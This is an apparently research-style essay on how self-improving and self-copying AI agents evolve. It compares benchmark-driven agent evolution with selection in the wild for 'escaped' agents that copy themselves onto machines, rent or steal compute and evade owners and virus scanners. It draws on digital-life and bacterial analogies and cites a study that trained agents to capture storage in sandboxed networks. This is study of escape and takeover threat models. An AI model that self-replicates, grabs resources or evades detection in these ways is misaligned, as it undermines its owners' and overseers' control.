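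Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix reported faults in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The table gives scores on the smaller sets of tasks that guided the search, both for the full system and for three versions that each lack one part.

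| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive reduced performance the most, because one poor change then becomes the basis for everything that follows. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent twice passed through a child that scored below its parent, and a search that always picked the top scorer might have abandoned that line. Self-improvement in the strict sense mattered less, since the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points when the starting agent wrote every change.

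The inventions were practical. Agents learned to view a few lines of a file at a time, replace a phrase without rewriting the whole file, and attempt a task several times, then have another model choose the best result.

The improvements varied widely in how well they carried over to other models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks when run on the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the starting agent. On OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33.0% against 23.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini did only slightly better than the starting agent on other models, solving 33.3% against 32.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36.8% against 35.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the Polyglot improvement may therefore have compensated for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

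Transfer between tasks was steadier. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, and the one evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against the starting agent's 20.0%. A run that used only Python exercises produced an agent about as good in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them. These results show that the agents did more than memorise answers, but the tests all involve programming, which is too narrow a range to establish a gain in general capability.

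### What the 2026 systems achieve

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, started from an agent running on a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Before any evolution, the agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench set, well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. Most of that advantage probably came from the underlying model, since better models had come out in the meantime. Evolution then raised the score to 78.3%. On 60 Polyglot tasks, it raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%.

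The Mendel system's new feature is the evidence it gives the parent agent for each edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the parent one failed attempt. Mendel can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, to reveal a recurring fault, or an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. The parent then tries to work out what the other agent did better, rather than copying its code. Without evidence from other lineages, the Polyglot score reached only 74.6%. The agent evolved on Polyglot also improved on two benchmarks not used in its evolution, rising from 16.7% to 26.7% on the harder SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. An agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, evolved on the same tasks with the same number of tests, dropped to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

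Other successors have been applied outside programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite both the part that does the task and the procedure that proposes improvements. Their agents went from 0% to 71% at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, though the first agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. A transfer test provides the best evidence here for something broader than coding skill. Improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot training then built agents for a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, and took them from 0% to 62% in 50 rounds. The original procedure made no progress in as many rounds. The evolved procedures kept notes on what had worked and tracked scores over time, which is useful in almost any search.

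In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their benchmark gets harder as the agents improve. The system may retire a problem once every agent in a generation has solved it, and it adds problems from the next level only once the best agent solves 70% of the current level. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 held-out problems, up from 12.7%. The best agent from a run with a fixed benchmark reached 32.0%. Both remain far below a workflow designed by people, which reaches 99.2% on the same kind of problem.

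### What the designer supplies

Designers give these searches frequent scores, free computing, protection from deletion, and an archive that keeps weak but promising variants. An agent in the wild would have to find substitutes or do without them.

Without a benchmark score, agents would still produce variants, but nothing would guide the search, and nearly half the children in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run were too broken to edit code at all. Survival is a kind of score, but a poor one to learn from. A failed coding task leaves a record of where the agent went wrong, and both the Darwin and Mendel systems base their edits on such records. When an owner wipes a disk, the record is erased too, and the surviving relatives may never learn of the failure. The tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Li and colleagues began with easy problems because selection has little to act on when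 nearly every attempt fails, but in the wild nobody would arrange the obstacles from easy to hard.

Free computing matters because testing is expensive. One SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, and a single 60-task test cost $350. A lineage that had to earn or steal this money would test fewer variants on fewer tasks. It would also have to account for the running costs of any improvement it found. Zhang and colleagues report that their better agents generally cost more to run. In the experiments by El and colleagues, the designed agents repaid their design costs on only two of four benchmarks, after about 15,000 questions. Making several attempts at each task is a good way to raise a score when someone else is paying, but it enlarges the lineage's footprint on a host whose owner watches the electricity bill. Cheaper tests would reduce the problem.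 Zhang and colleagues spent only about $5 to test an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks.

Without protection from deletion, good variants would often disappear before later ones could build on them. An agent that scores badly in the Darwin Gödel Machine is less likely to become a parent, but its code stays safe, and a faulty child can't harm its parent. In the wild, a child that crashes the machine they share may get both of them deleted. Suppose a useful invention depends on a line of ten ancestors, each of which exists as a single copy and has an 80% chance of surviving long enough to reproduce. The whole line would survive about 11% of the time. A lineage could protect itself by making several exact copies of each variant before trying another change, but the copying would use resources that a benchmark search can put into new ideas.

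The archive is the item that experimenters have removed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, removing it cut the gain on SWE-bench from 30 points to 3 and eliminated the gain on Polyglot. In *Hyperagents*, the paper-review score stayed at zero in the median run without it. Lacking an archive would hurt a wild population somewhat less, because older variants survive in places that owners haven't searched. But a temporarily worse variant has to survive while it is worse. An agent could also store old versions on captured disks, though this would take more space and increase the chance of discovery.

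### When deletion is the only score

Even a designer's score can be too noisy to guide selection. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) concluded this in November in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, after 1,030 evolution runs with seven methods and six models. To study selection on its own, they tested 100 variants of an agent's written instructions on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The selection rule used the result of one attempt per task. Seven to fourteen further attempts gave a better estimate of how good each variant was.

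In head-to-head comparisons, the selection rule picked the better variant 49.7% of the time (±1.9 points), which is no better than chance. Regressions, meaning variants worse than the instructions they would replace, made up 30.5% of the candidates but 62.1% of those the rule accepted. The 62.1% figure is too uncertain (±43 points) to show that selection did worse than chance, but it gives no evidence that selection filtered out the bad variants. Language models acting as judges, with access to the full record of each attempt, did no better.

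Better variants existed, but the search failed to identify them. A separate test showed that picking the truly best of 100 variants for each task would have beaten the result expected from luck by about 3 points. Over whole runs, two of the methods showed gains of 7 to 9 points in their own scores, but careful retesting found changes between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

Zeng and colleagues also examined the large gains that earlier papers reported. Adding one well-chosen sentence to the original agent's instructions typically recovered 90% of the gain, often because it produced the answer format that an automatic grader required. After they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Evolution had found the shortcuts because their effects were large enough to distinguish from noise.

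This doesn't refute the results of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which was not among the seven methods. It scored agents on more tasks, and luck is unlikely to explain why an agent solved three times as many problems as its ancestor on a model it never evolved with. Luck could more easily explain smaller differences, such as the Mendel system's lead over the Huxley system of three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench.

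Deletion gives much less information than a benchmark, because each copy supplies one result, at an unpredictable time, and is then gone. Suppose a population holds steady, with each copy making one new copy a month on average and owners removing copies at the same rate. If owners remove a new variant 2% less often, a lineage that starts from one copy of it still dies out 98 times in 100, by the extinction formula given earlier. If the lineage survives its early months, it takes about 19 years to grow from 1% of the population to half. A variant that halves the removal rate dies out 50 times in 100, and otherwise grows from 1% to half in about nine months.

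Survival selection has one advantage over a designer who scores each variant once. When thousands of copies carry a variant, their good and bad luck averages out, and the better variant spreads without anyone having to identify it. But most improvements with small or indirect effects on survival disappear while they are still rare, and the ones that last tend to have large, direct effects. General capability usually improves by small steps in these systems, and each step would probably change the removal rate very little. A trick for avoiding one common virus scanner could change it a lot. In a benchmark, someone would fix such a shortcut, but in the wild it increases fitness.

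### Coding as a shared skill

The analogy with benchmark evolution might still hold if both kinds of selection reward the same skill, most obviously coding. An escaped agent could use coding to install itself on unfamiliar machines, repair its own faults, write tools for breaking in and earn money. It would also use coding to write better offspring, which is the second benefit the Darwin Gödel Machine gets from every improvement. If coding skill raises survival, then selection for survival would raise coding skill without a scorer, and the transfer results suggest that some of the gain would carry over to other programming tasks.

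How much capability would rise depends on how often agents need it to survive. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about self-improvement in *Hyperagents*. If the benchmark were poetry, an agent that wrote better poems would not thereby get better at editing its own code. For a self-copying agent, the link between survival and capability can also weaken over time. Once one ancestor has written a working installer, its descendants can run the inherited copy without being able to write one. A lineage may need new programs only when its surroundings change, whereas a benchmark requires them continually.

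Suppose that in the steady population described earlier, one copying attempt in 20 needs new code, and a variant gets that code right 60% of the time while its relatives get it right 50% of the time. The variant's copying rate is then about 0.5% higher than theirs, and a lineage starting from one such copy dies out more than 99 times in 100. If every attempt needed new code, the same improvement would raise the copying rate by 20%, and the lineage would survive about one time in six.

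## When selection strips abilities away

The quiet prediction assumes that skills a lineage has stopped using, such as writing an installer that it now inherits, will fade or at least stop growing. The argument for expecting them to disappear has three premises:

- Carrying an ability has a cost, such as memory, copying time or a greater risk of discovery.
- An ability that plays no part in survival brings nothing in return.
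- Variants with lower costs leave more copies.

If all of this is true of a population, variants without the unused ability will gradually replace variants that have it. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and general capability would be negative. Some well-studied populations satisfy these premises much better than others.

### Viral RNA in a test tube

The clearest example of such loss is an experiment on Qβ, an RNA virus that infects bacteria. In nature, the RNA has to encode the virus's protein coat and part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put the RNA in a test tube with raw materials and a ready-made supply of the enzyme, so the RNA only had to be copied. They transferred a small sample to a fresh tube 74 times, shortening the time between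 transfers in steps from 20 minutes to 5, which favoured the molecules that the enzyme finished copying first.

After the fourth transfer, less than two hours into the copying, the tubes stopped producing infectious RNA. By the ninth, no full-length RNA remained, and by the 74th the molecule had lost 83% of its genome. New molecules now appeared 15 times as fast as at the start. Their shorter length accounts for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster synthesis, because the enzyme made more RNA per minute when it copied the new molecule. The survivors were both smaller and better at getting copied, much like the high-yield survivors in the footprint model. Random fragments of the viral RNA can't complete the copying process, so the survivors were more than arbitrary pieces of the original.

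The experimenters made every premise true by removing all use for the lost genes and keeping the intervals short enough that copying time was decisive. Copying time might matter much less to an agent. Sending 18 gigabytes of weights over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes 24 minutes. If the agent copies itself once a month, halving the file saves 12 minutes out of about 43,000, so selection would barely favor the smaller file. But for a worm that copies itself again as soon as it arrives, saving the same 12 minutes could nearly double how fast it spreads.

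### Programs that borrowed their neighbours' code

Viral RNA doesn't compute anything, so programs that copy themselves are a closer comparison to AI lineages. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built and filled with such programs. Ray wrote their ancestor himself, in 80 instructions. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. Random errors changed some of the programs, and no scorer judged the results. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs to make room, generally starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

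In Tierra, parasites only 45 instructions long appeared within the first few million instructions of running time. Tierran programs find their own parts by searching for short marker patterns. In one mutant, a single changed bit turned the marker for the copying code into the marker for the program's end. The mutant therefore calculated its length as 45, and its offspring lacked the copying code. They could still reproduce because programs in Tierra can run each other's code. When a parasite searched for the missing marker, it found the one in a neighbour and used the neighbour's copying code. If parasites became too common, many had no host within reach and could not reproduce, so their numbers fell until the hosts recovered.

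No ability matters more to survival in Tierra than copying, yet the parasites lost their own copying code and used their neighbors' instead. Selection can therefore strip away even an essential ability if the surroundings supply it. An agent could similarly drop its own tools and rely on software already installed on its hosts.

Later, 79-instruction hosts evolved resistance to the 45-instruction parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live alongside these hosts. Another type of program, 80 instructions long, captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy itself, which drove the parasites to extinction. Next, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, as did 27-instruction cheats that exploited them. The methods became more intricate, but none of these programs was longer than the ancestor.

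Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that, under selection for small size, the shortest program that could copy itself without help had 22 instructions. It needed 146 processor steps to reproduce, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Other runs never got below 27 or 30 instructions, however long they continued. One program of 36 instructions copied three instructions on each pass through its loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use. Ray considered its method much more complex than the ancestor's, although the program was less than half the size.

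Whether the programs shrank depended on how Tierra shared out processor time. Ray could make each program's share proportional to its length raised to a power *p*. Copying time is roughly proportional to length, so when *p* is 0 and all programs get equal time, a program half as long makes about twice as many copies. When *p* is 1, length makes no difference, and when *p* is above 1, longer programs make more copies. In runs with *p* at 1, the programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800. When Ray favoured long programs, one run produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions.

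Ordinary computers don't give a program extra processor time for being long, so an agent's situation is closer to the Tierra runs that favoured small size. However, an agent can use its abilities to earn money and rent more computing time, which Tierra's programs could not do.

### Bacteria with very few genes

Some bacteria have been through a similar process over millions of years. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and makes amino acids that are missing from their diet. Its genome is about a tenth as large as that of its relative *E. coli*. *Bacterial genome reductions* attributes the difference to the host, which supplies many of the functions *Buchnera* has lost. *The frontier between cell and organelle* reports that one strain has only 362 protein-coding genes.

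*Vidania*, a bacterium found in sap-sucking insects called planthoppers, has gone much further. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) report that the two smallest genomes they found have 68 and 62 protein-coding genes with known functions. The common ancestor had at least 169 genes. The two strains belong to insect groups that separated about 263 million years ago, and they reached almost the same gene set independently. Both can still make the amino acid phenylalanine for the host but have lost the ability to make six others. In both insects, other bacteria carry most of the genes for making amino acids. Michalik and colleagues found many losses and no gains across all the lineages they compared.

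Saving resources may have little to do with some of these losses. Only a few bacteria pass from a mother insect to each of her offspring, and in such small groups a deletion can spread by chance even if it is slightly harmful. The bacteria also rarely meet others from which they could get a lost gene back.

Selection explains the small genomes of SAR11, a group of free-living bacteria that makes up about a quarter of the bacterial cells in the sunlit ocean, better than luck does. Its genomes are 1.4 to 1.6 million DNA letters long, with about 500 genes common to the whole group, according to *Comparative and Phylogenomic Evidence That the Alphaproteobacterium HIMB59 Is Not a Member*. At one gene per thousand letters, typical of bacteria, each cell has roughly 1,500 genes. *Natural variation in SAR11 marine bacterioplankton genomes inferred from metagenomic data* gives the usual explanation,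 called streamlining. Luck matters little in very large populations, so selection can remove DNA whose only disadvantage is the slight burden of copying it.

*Functional unknomics of the SAR11 clade reveal hidden genetic potential* describes how SAR11 has lost the ability to swim, many defences against viruses and much of the machinery for switching genes on and off. Several of these abilities help bacteria respond to change. *Trophic Specialization Results in Genomic Reduction in Free-Living Marine Idiomarina Bacteria* notes that bacteria with small genomes seem to prefer stable habitats, while biologists assume that those with large genomes are more versatile. If the same is true of agents, one that stays on one computer has more to gain from losing abilities than one that keeps moving to unfamiliar machines.

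Selection in the ocean doesn't always favour small genomes, though. In SAR202, another group of ocean bacteria, genomes range from 1.1 to 5.1 million letters, and *Genome-streamlined SAR202 bacteria are widely present and active in the euphotic ocean* classes only about 18% of them as streamlined. *Ecogenomics and functional biogeography of the Roseobacter group in the global oceans* reports that genomes shrank in some lineages of a third group and expanded in a related one. An evolving population of agents might likewise contain both small specialists and large generalists.

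### When abilities bring a return

In two digital experiments, extra abilities did bring a benefit. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied self-copying programs in a simulated world called Avida. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 needed for efficient copying and 35 that did nothing. Programs ran faster if they could perform any of nine logic operations on strings of bits. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings bit by bit and reports where they match.

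When Lenski and colleagues rewarded every operation, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler operations, it still evolved in 124 of 360. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. The EQU-only populations had smaller genomes and shorter generations, and on average they produced nearly twice as many variants as the populations that got every reward. EQU did not evolve in them because selection did not preserve the simpler operations from which it could be built. In the first EQU program that Lenski and colleagues analysed in detail, 35 instructions were essential to EQU, and 22 of these were also essential to simpler operations.

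The rewards were large and multiplied together, so a program that could perform all nine operations ran about 34 million times as fast as one that could perform none. Avida also gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, like Tierra's size-neutral setting, so extra code was not automatically a disadvantage. Even so, new abilities often displaced old ones. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one simpler operation, and 20 would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded. A wild lineage could build up a complex skill this way only if the simpler versions also helped it survive.

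Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) found in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that much smaller rewards can be enough. They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs, none of them designed to copy itself. The system repeatedly joins two programs end to end and runs the combined code. If the code happens to overwrite the second program with the first, the first has reproduced. Before each pairing, a program takes a short arithmetic test. A program that fails has a 30% chance of going on to interact. Passing raises that chance to as much as 100%, minus a deduction for slow running, so the advantage is at most about threefold.

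The first successful copiers were chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and took up all 32 bytes of a program. As they spread, they displaced programs that could do arithmetic, and the number of tasks solved fell. Later copiers used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The basic version needed only four bytes, which left 28 for arithmetic, and the number of tasks solved rose again.

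The compact copiers eventually took over even without a test, because a random change to a spare byte does no harm, but the test made this happen much sooner. When Cicala and colleagues disabled the block-copying instruction, a longer copying loop evolved in its place, but within ten million rounds it fully took over only in the runs with a test. Rewards for solving problems therefore made the copying code more compact. A lineage of agents might likewise shrink the part of itself that handles survival and use the freed space to become more capable.

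Spare bytes also never slowed down copying, because every program was 32 bytes long whatever it contained. In Spiegelman's test tubes, unused genes did slow it down. When the team increased the deduction for slow running, however, programs solved tasks at about the same rate but in fewer steps, often by stopping as soon as they had the answer. As long as an ability is rewarded, then, a penalty for using it may make it more efficient rather than eliminate it.

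The soup results also matched Avida's on the importance of easier problems. When programs could occasionally interact with others working on different tasks, some learned to solve hard ones. Populations that worked on a single task in isolation solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, even though each population had 32 times as many programs.

### The typical lineage and the most complex one

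These experiments leave open which members of a population we should look at. Life on Earth began with simple organisms and now includes whales, but most organisms are still bacteria. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that we don't need a general push towards complexity to explain this. The first organisms were about as simple as living things can be, so their descendants had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler.

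*Evolutionary Trends* describes the biologist Daniel McShea's 1994 distinction between driven and passive trends. In a driven trend, the forces on different lineages mostly push the same way. In a passive trend, they push in various directions, and the average may rise only because there is a floor below which no lineage can go. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the minimum rises along with the average and the maximum. It does in a driven trend, but in a passive trend the simplest members stay near the floor.

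A small model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 243 lineages all start at complexity level 1, the lowest at which they can survive. In each generation, every lineage has a 20% chance of moving up a level and, if it is above level 1, a 30% chance of moving down. Losses are therefore more likely than gains. The numbers eventually settle so that each level has two-thirds as many lineages as the one below:

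| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages at the start | 243 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lineages after many generations | 81 | 54 | 36 | 24 | 16 | 32 |

The most common level (the mode) is still 1, but the mean has risen from 1 to 3, and the most complex lineage will usually be at about level 14. With a million lineages, the most complex would be at about level 35, but the mode and the mean would not change. The same population could therefore seem to support either prediction, depending on whether we looked at its most common members or its most complex one.

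The starting point matters just as much. If all the lineages began at level 20, the same probabilities would lower the mean by about a tenth of a level per generation at first, and the mean would again settle at 3. An agent built on a language model starts far above the floor, since computer worms of a few kilobytes were copying themselves decades ago. The passive trend that produced whales would therefore tend to make such agents simpler on average. *C(g)* is an average, so it would show this decline but could hide a few highly capable lineages, which might be the ones defenders most need to know about.

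### Abilities that share the same weights

The comparison with genes is weakest for the loss of a single ability. A bacterium that loses an unused gene has less DNA to copy. A language model's abilities, by contrast, overlap across the same weights, so it has no separate block for Portuguese that it could delete. Most models also do about the same amount of calculation for each word whatever the subject. A descendant that forgot Portuguese would have the same 18-gigabyte file and the same electricity bill, with no savings for selection to favour. Engineers can sometimes remove weights that matter little for a chosen task, but heavy cuts usually damage other abilities, possibly including some that the agent needs.

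Unused abilities in the weights could decay even if losing them saved no resources. If a lineage kept training its model on a narrow set of tasks, the training might damage the model's other skills, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Selection for survival wouldn't repair skills that the lineage didn't use. This decay would resemble the chance gene losses in bacteria that live inside insects more than the streamlining of SAR11. A lineage that copied its weights exactly would keep its unused skills, such as Portuguese.

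Prompts and agent code are much more like genes. An agent can delete a page of bookkeeping instructions without affecting the rest, which saves some computation each time the model would have read it. Selection should therefore strip unused text and code first. Prompts and code also hold everything the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems gained through evolution. A lineage could lose all of those gains, but its general capability would not fall below the bare model's as long as it kept that model.

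A lineage might lose its general capability in a single generation. If its nightly routine no longer required any judgement, a variant could replace the model with a 20-kilobyte script, about a millionth of the model's size. This would save far more space than any number of smaller deletions.

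## Selection experiments with language-model agents

In 2026, two groups applied selection to agents built on language models and recorded how the agents' abilities changed. One group varied the agents' prompts and removed agents that ran out of money. The other trained successive versions of a model on behaviour that had gained the model storage space.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed each round. The agents all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. They had a tool for submitting answers but no calculator.

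Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token (a word or part of a word) the agent produced cost 1 unit. An agent left the population when its balance dropped below zero. The program then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation" for a newcomer. In a neutral version without money, the program replaced two randomly chosen agents per round with rewritten copies of randomly chosen parents.

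The agents knew nothing about the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan for the market. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version. The last column shows how many of the 20 founders still had descendants at the end.

| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round | Agents replaced per round | Founding lineages left |
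|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 | 6.7 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. An average founder lost 215 units per round in the accuracy market and 209 in the token market, so both would go bankrupt in the fifth round. By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was earning 70 units, while the average agent in the token market was still losing 60 because agents there broke even only at 100 tokens. A longer run might have produced even terser agents.

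The neutral version estimates the copying term of the Price equation, which is the change between parent and offspring. Since removals and parents were both chosen at random, the covariance between fitness and accuracy should average about zero over ten runs, leaving the effect of Claude rewriting prompts. Accuracy rose by 29 points, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). If the rise was real, rewriting tended to make prompts produce more accurate arithmetic. With 2 of 20 agents replaced per round, an average agent in the last round was about 2.4 rewrites away from its founder, so each rewrite would have added about 12 points.

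In the token market, where turnover was almost the same, rewriting would probably have raised accuracy to about 67% without selection. Selection cancelled that gain and lowered accuracy by another 27 points. In the accuracy market, agents were replaced less than half as often, so copying had fewer chances to raise accuracy. The 27-point gap between 94% and 67% therefore probably understates selection's effect there. These estimates assume that a rewrite has the same effect in every version, which may be wrong, since rewriting could change an instruction to stay silent differently from an instruction to work carefully. The rise in tokens in the accuracy market is harder to attribute to selection, because the final figure of 443 was not significantly higher than the neutral 383.

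### Why accuracy fell when only tokens cost money

Selection in the token market acted on token use, not accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because the two were correlated. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral version alone, so selection did not create it. A language model without a calculator multiplies large numbers more reliably if it writes out the steps, which uses tokens. Selection for short answers therefore removed the working that made answers right.

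The prompts show how this happened. Late in the accuracy market, they contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step", while late in the token market they contained "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten token-market runs, but none of the neutral runs, every agent in the last round descended from one founder.

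The correlation between output length and accuracy depends on the task and the tools. With a calculator, an agent could get the right answer from one short call, so the tersest agents might also be the most accurate. Even without tools, writing more does not always help. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-weight model answered 41.4% of a set of hard science questions correctly with 2,000 tokens and 55.6% with 10,000, but only 53.1% with 16,000. Penalizing such a model for the tokens it uses could at first make it slightly more accurate.

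The token market is weaker evidence for the quiet prediction than its numbers suggest. The price of tokens stood in for footprint, but nothing in the market tried to find and delete the agents. Their losses grew steadily with every token, whereas an owner who finds an agent deletes it at once. Two agents that use the same number of tokens may also look very different to an owner, one far more suspicious than the other. The market also paid for wrong answers, so being right earned nothing extra, and the footprint model already predicts a decline in that case.

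Pilgrim and colleagues also measured accuracy on the kind of problem they used for selection, not on held-out tasks. A prompt that forbids writing out the working would probably hurt an agent on other problems that need several steps. But the model's weights never changed, so deleting one sentence from the prompt could restore the ability.

### When mistakes and resources both cost money

Agents that must support themselves will often pay for both their errors and their resources. Pilgrim and colleagues propose a mixed market as a follow-up, and their figures allow a rough forecast. If a market fined wrong answers 500 units and also charged for tokens, an accurate agent, with the final averages of the accuracy market, would earn 70 units per round before token charges. A terse agent, with the final averages of the token market, would lose 350. The accurate agent would do better at any price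 below about 1.5 units per token, but it would make a profit only below about 0.16. Between those prices, selection would favour accuracy, but both agents would go bankrupt. With both original charges in force, the terse agent would go bankrupt in the second round and the accurate one in the third.

*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution over a Menu of LLMs* (Borthwick, 2026) describes a search that evolved agents written as Python programs, which could call nine language models at different prices. The agents competed at data-science programming and at finding scientific papers. Another model read the results and wrote each new candidate. The score rewarded correct work and deducted a penalty only when average spending went over a set limit.

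In the four runs that Borthwick tracked in detail, the program's held-out score, spending and length rose at every checkpoint. When Claude Fable 5 wrote the candidates, the finished agents spent 78% to 99% of their spending limit. This matches the footprint model's prediction for owners who react only above a threshold. An agent also stayed just under a limit on quotation length. Long quotations from papers had begun to raise the cost of grading, so Borthwick capped them at 2,500 characters, and an agent in the next comparable run cut its own off at 2,400. However, the model that wrote these agents had read the rules, whereas blind selection could find a threshold only by losing the copies that crossed it.

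A tight budget reduced the agents' ability but left most of it intact. The best programming agent solved 87.3% of problems at 5.4 cents each, while the cheapest solved 73.7% at 0.2 cents each, a 27-fold reduction in cost. The cheapest agent made a single call to a fairly strong model with a short prompt, then used ordinary code to tidy up the answer.

Use of a resource tends to grow when selection doesn't penalize it. Büssing, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *MO-CAPO*, evolved prompts for accuracy and low cost. When they left input length out of the cost, inputs became more than twice as long on arithmetic problems and more than three times as long on a task of telling opinions from facts. By the same logic, an owner who monitors processor use but not disk use might end up with agents that use little processor time and a lot of disk space.

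With both charges in place, Büssing and colleagues kept every prompt that no other prompt beat on both accuracy and cost. The prompts they kept ranged from cheap and moderately accurate to expensive and accurate. By contrast, *CRAFT* (2026) reports that searches for accuracy alone, low cost alone, or one fixed mixture of the two each settled in a narrow part of that range. Agents spread over hosts with different tolerances might therefore keep more variety than agents in a single market.

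### Changing the weights to make answers shorter

These searches did not change the models' weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts them to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, so it can test whether the link between long answers and correct ones is built into the model. It differs from selection among copies but puts similar pressure on the same two traits.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics, with a bonus for correct answers that were short. In one run, its average output on a test of 500 problems fell by 59%, from 5,553 tokens to 2,255, while accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.4%, so much of the original output was evidently unnecessary. *DLER* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes cuts of more than 70% with higher accuracy than earlier shortening methods.

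The same rule was unreliable. When Lee and colleagues repeated the run from a different random start, accuracy ended at 59.6%. When they also penalised wrong answers for their length, accuracy collapsed in all three runs, even when this penalty was one-thirtieth the size of the bonus. They trace part of the problem to the way the training method compares several answers to one question. If all the answers are wrong, their scores differ only because of length, so the method rewards the shorter ones.

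A lineage could get stuck in the same way. If none of its variants can solve a new problem, the ones that use the fewest resources on it leave the most copies. Selection then favours giving up early, which makes it less likely that any later variant will work long enough to find a solution.

### Training on captured storage

In *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026), agents could act on computers, whereas those in the market could only answer questions. Three lineages, named Terese, Miri and Katalin, started from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion weights. Each agent worked in a network of sandboxes that imitated ordinary Linux machines, with files, permissions and passwords. It explored the network, listed ways to gain storage space and wrote code to try them. If the code failed, the agent had up to three chances to repair it.

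The system kept the records of an attempt only if the agent ended up with more usable space. After collecting about 4,500 of these records, Dodgson and colleagues used them to train a new adapter, which they attached to the original model to make the next version. Each version therefore started from the original weights and inherited only recorded behaviour.

Up to version 5, every lineage trained on all its earlier records. After that, Terese kept using all of them, Miri used records from the three latest versions, and Katalin used records from the three best-performing versions. The table shows the average share of all storage that agents captured in separate tests, with 300 attempts per version.

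| Lineage | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 11 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | 3.1% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| Miri | 3.4% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | 4.3% | 8.9% | 10.5% | 5.7% |

Terese eventually captured more than five times as much as it had at first, and over half of that gain came from the first round of training. Miri improved more slowly, and Katalin lost most of its gains at version 12. Dodgson and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of records. They argue that Katalin's best performances came from different periods and did not fit together, while Miri kept only strategies that its agents went on using.

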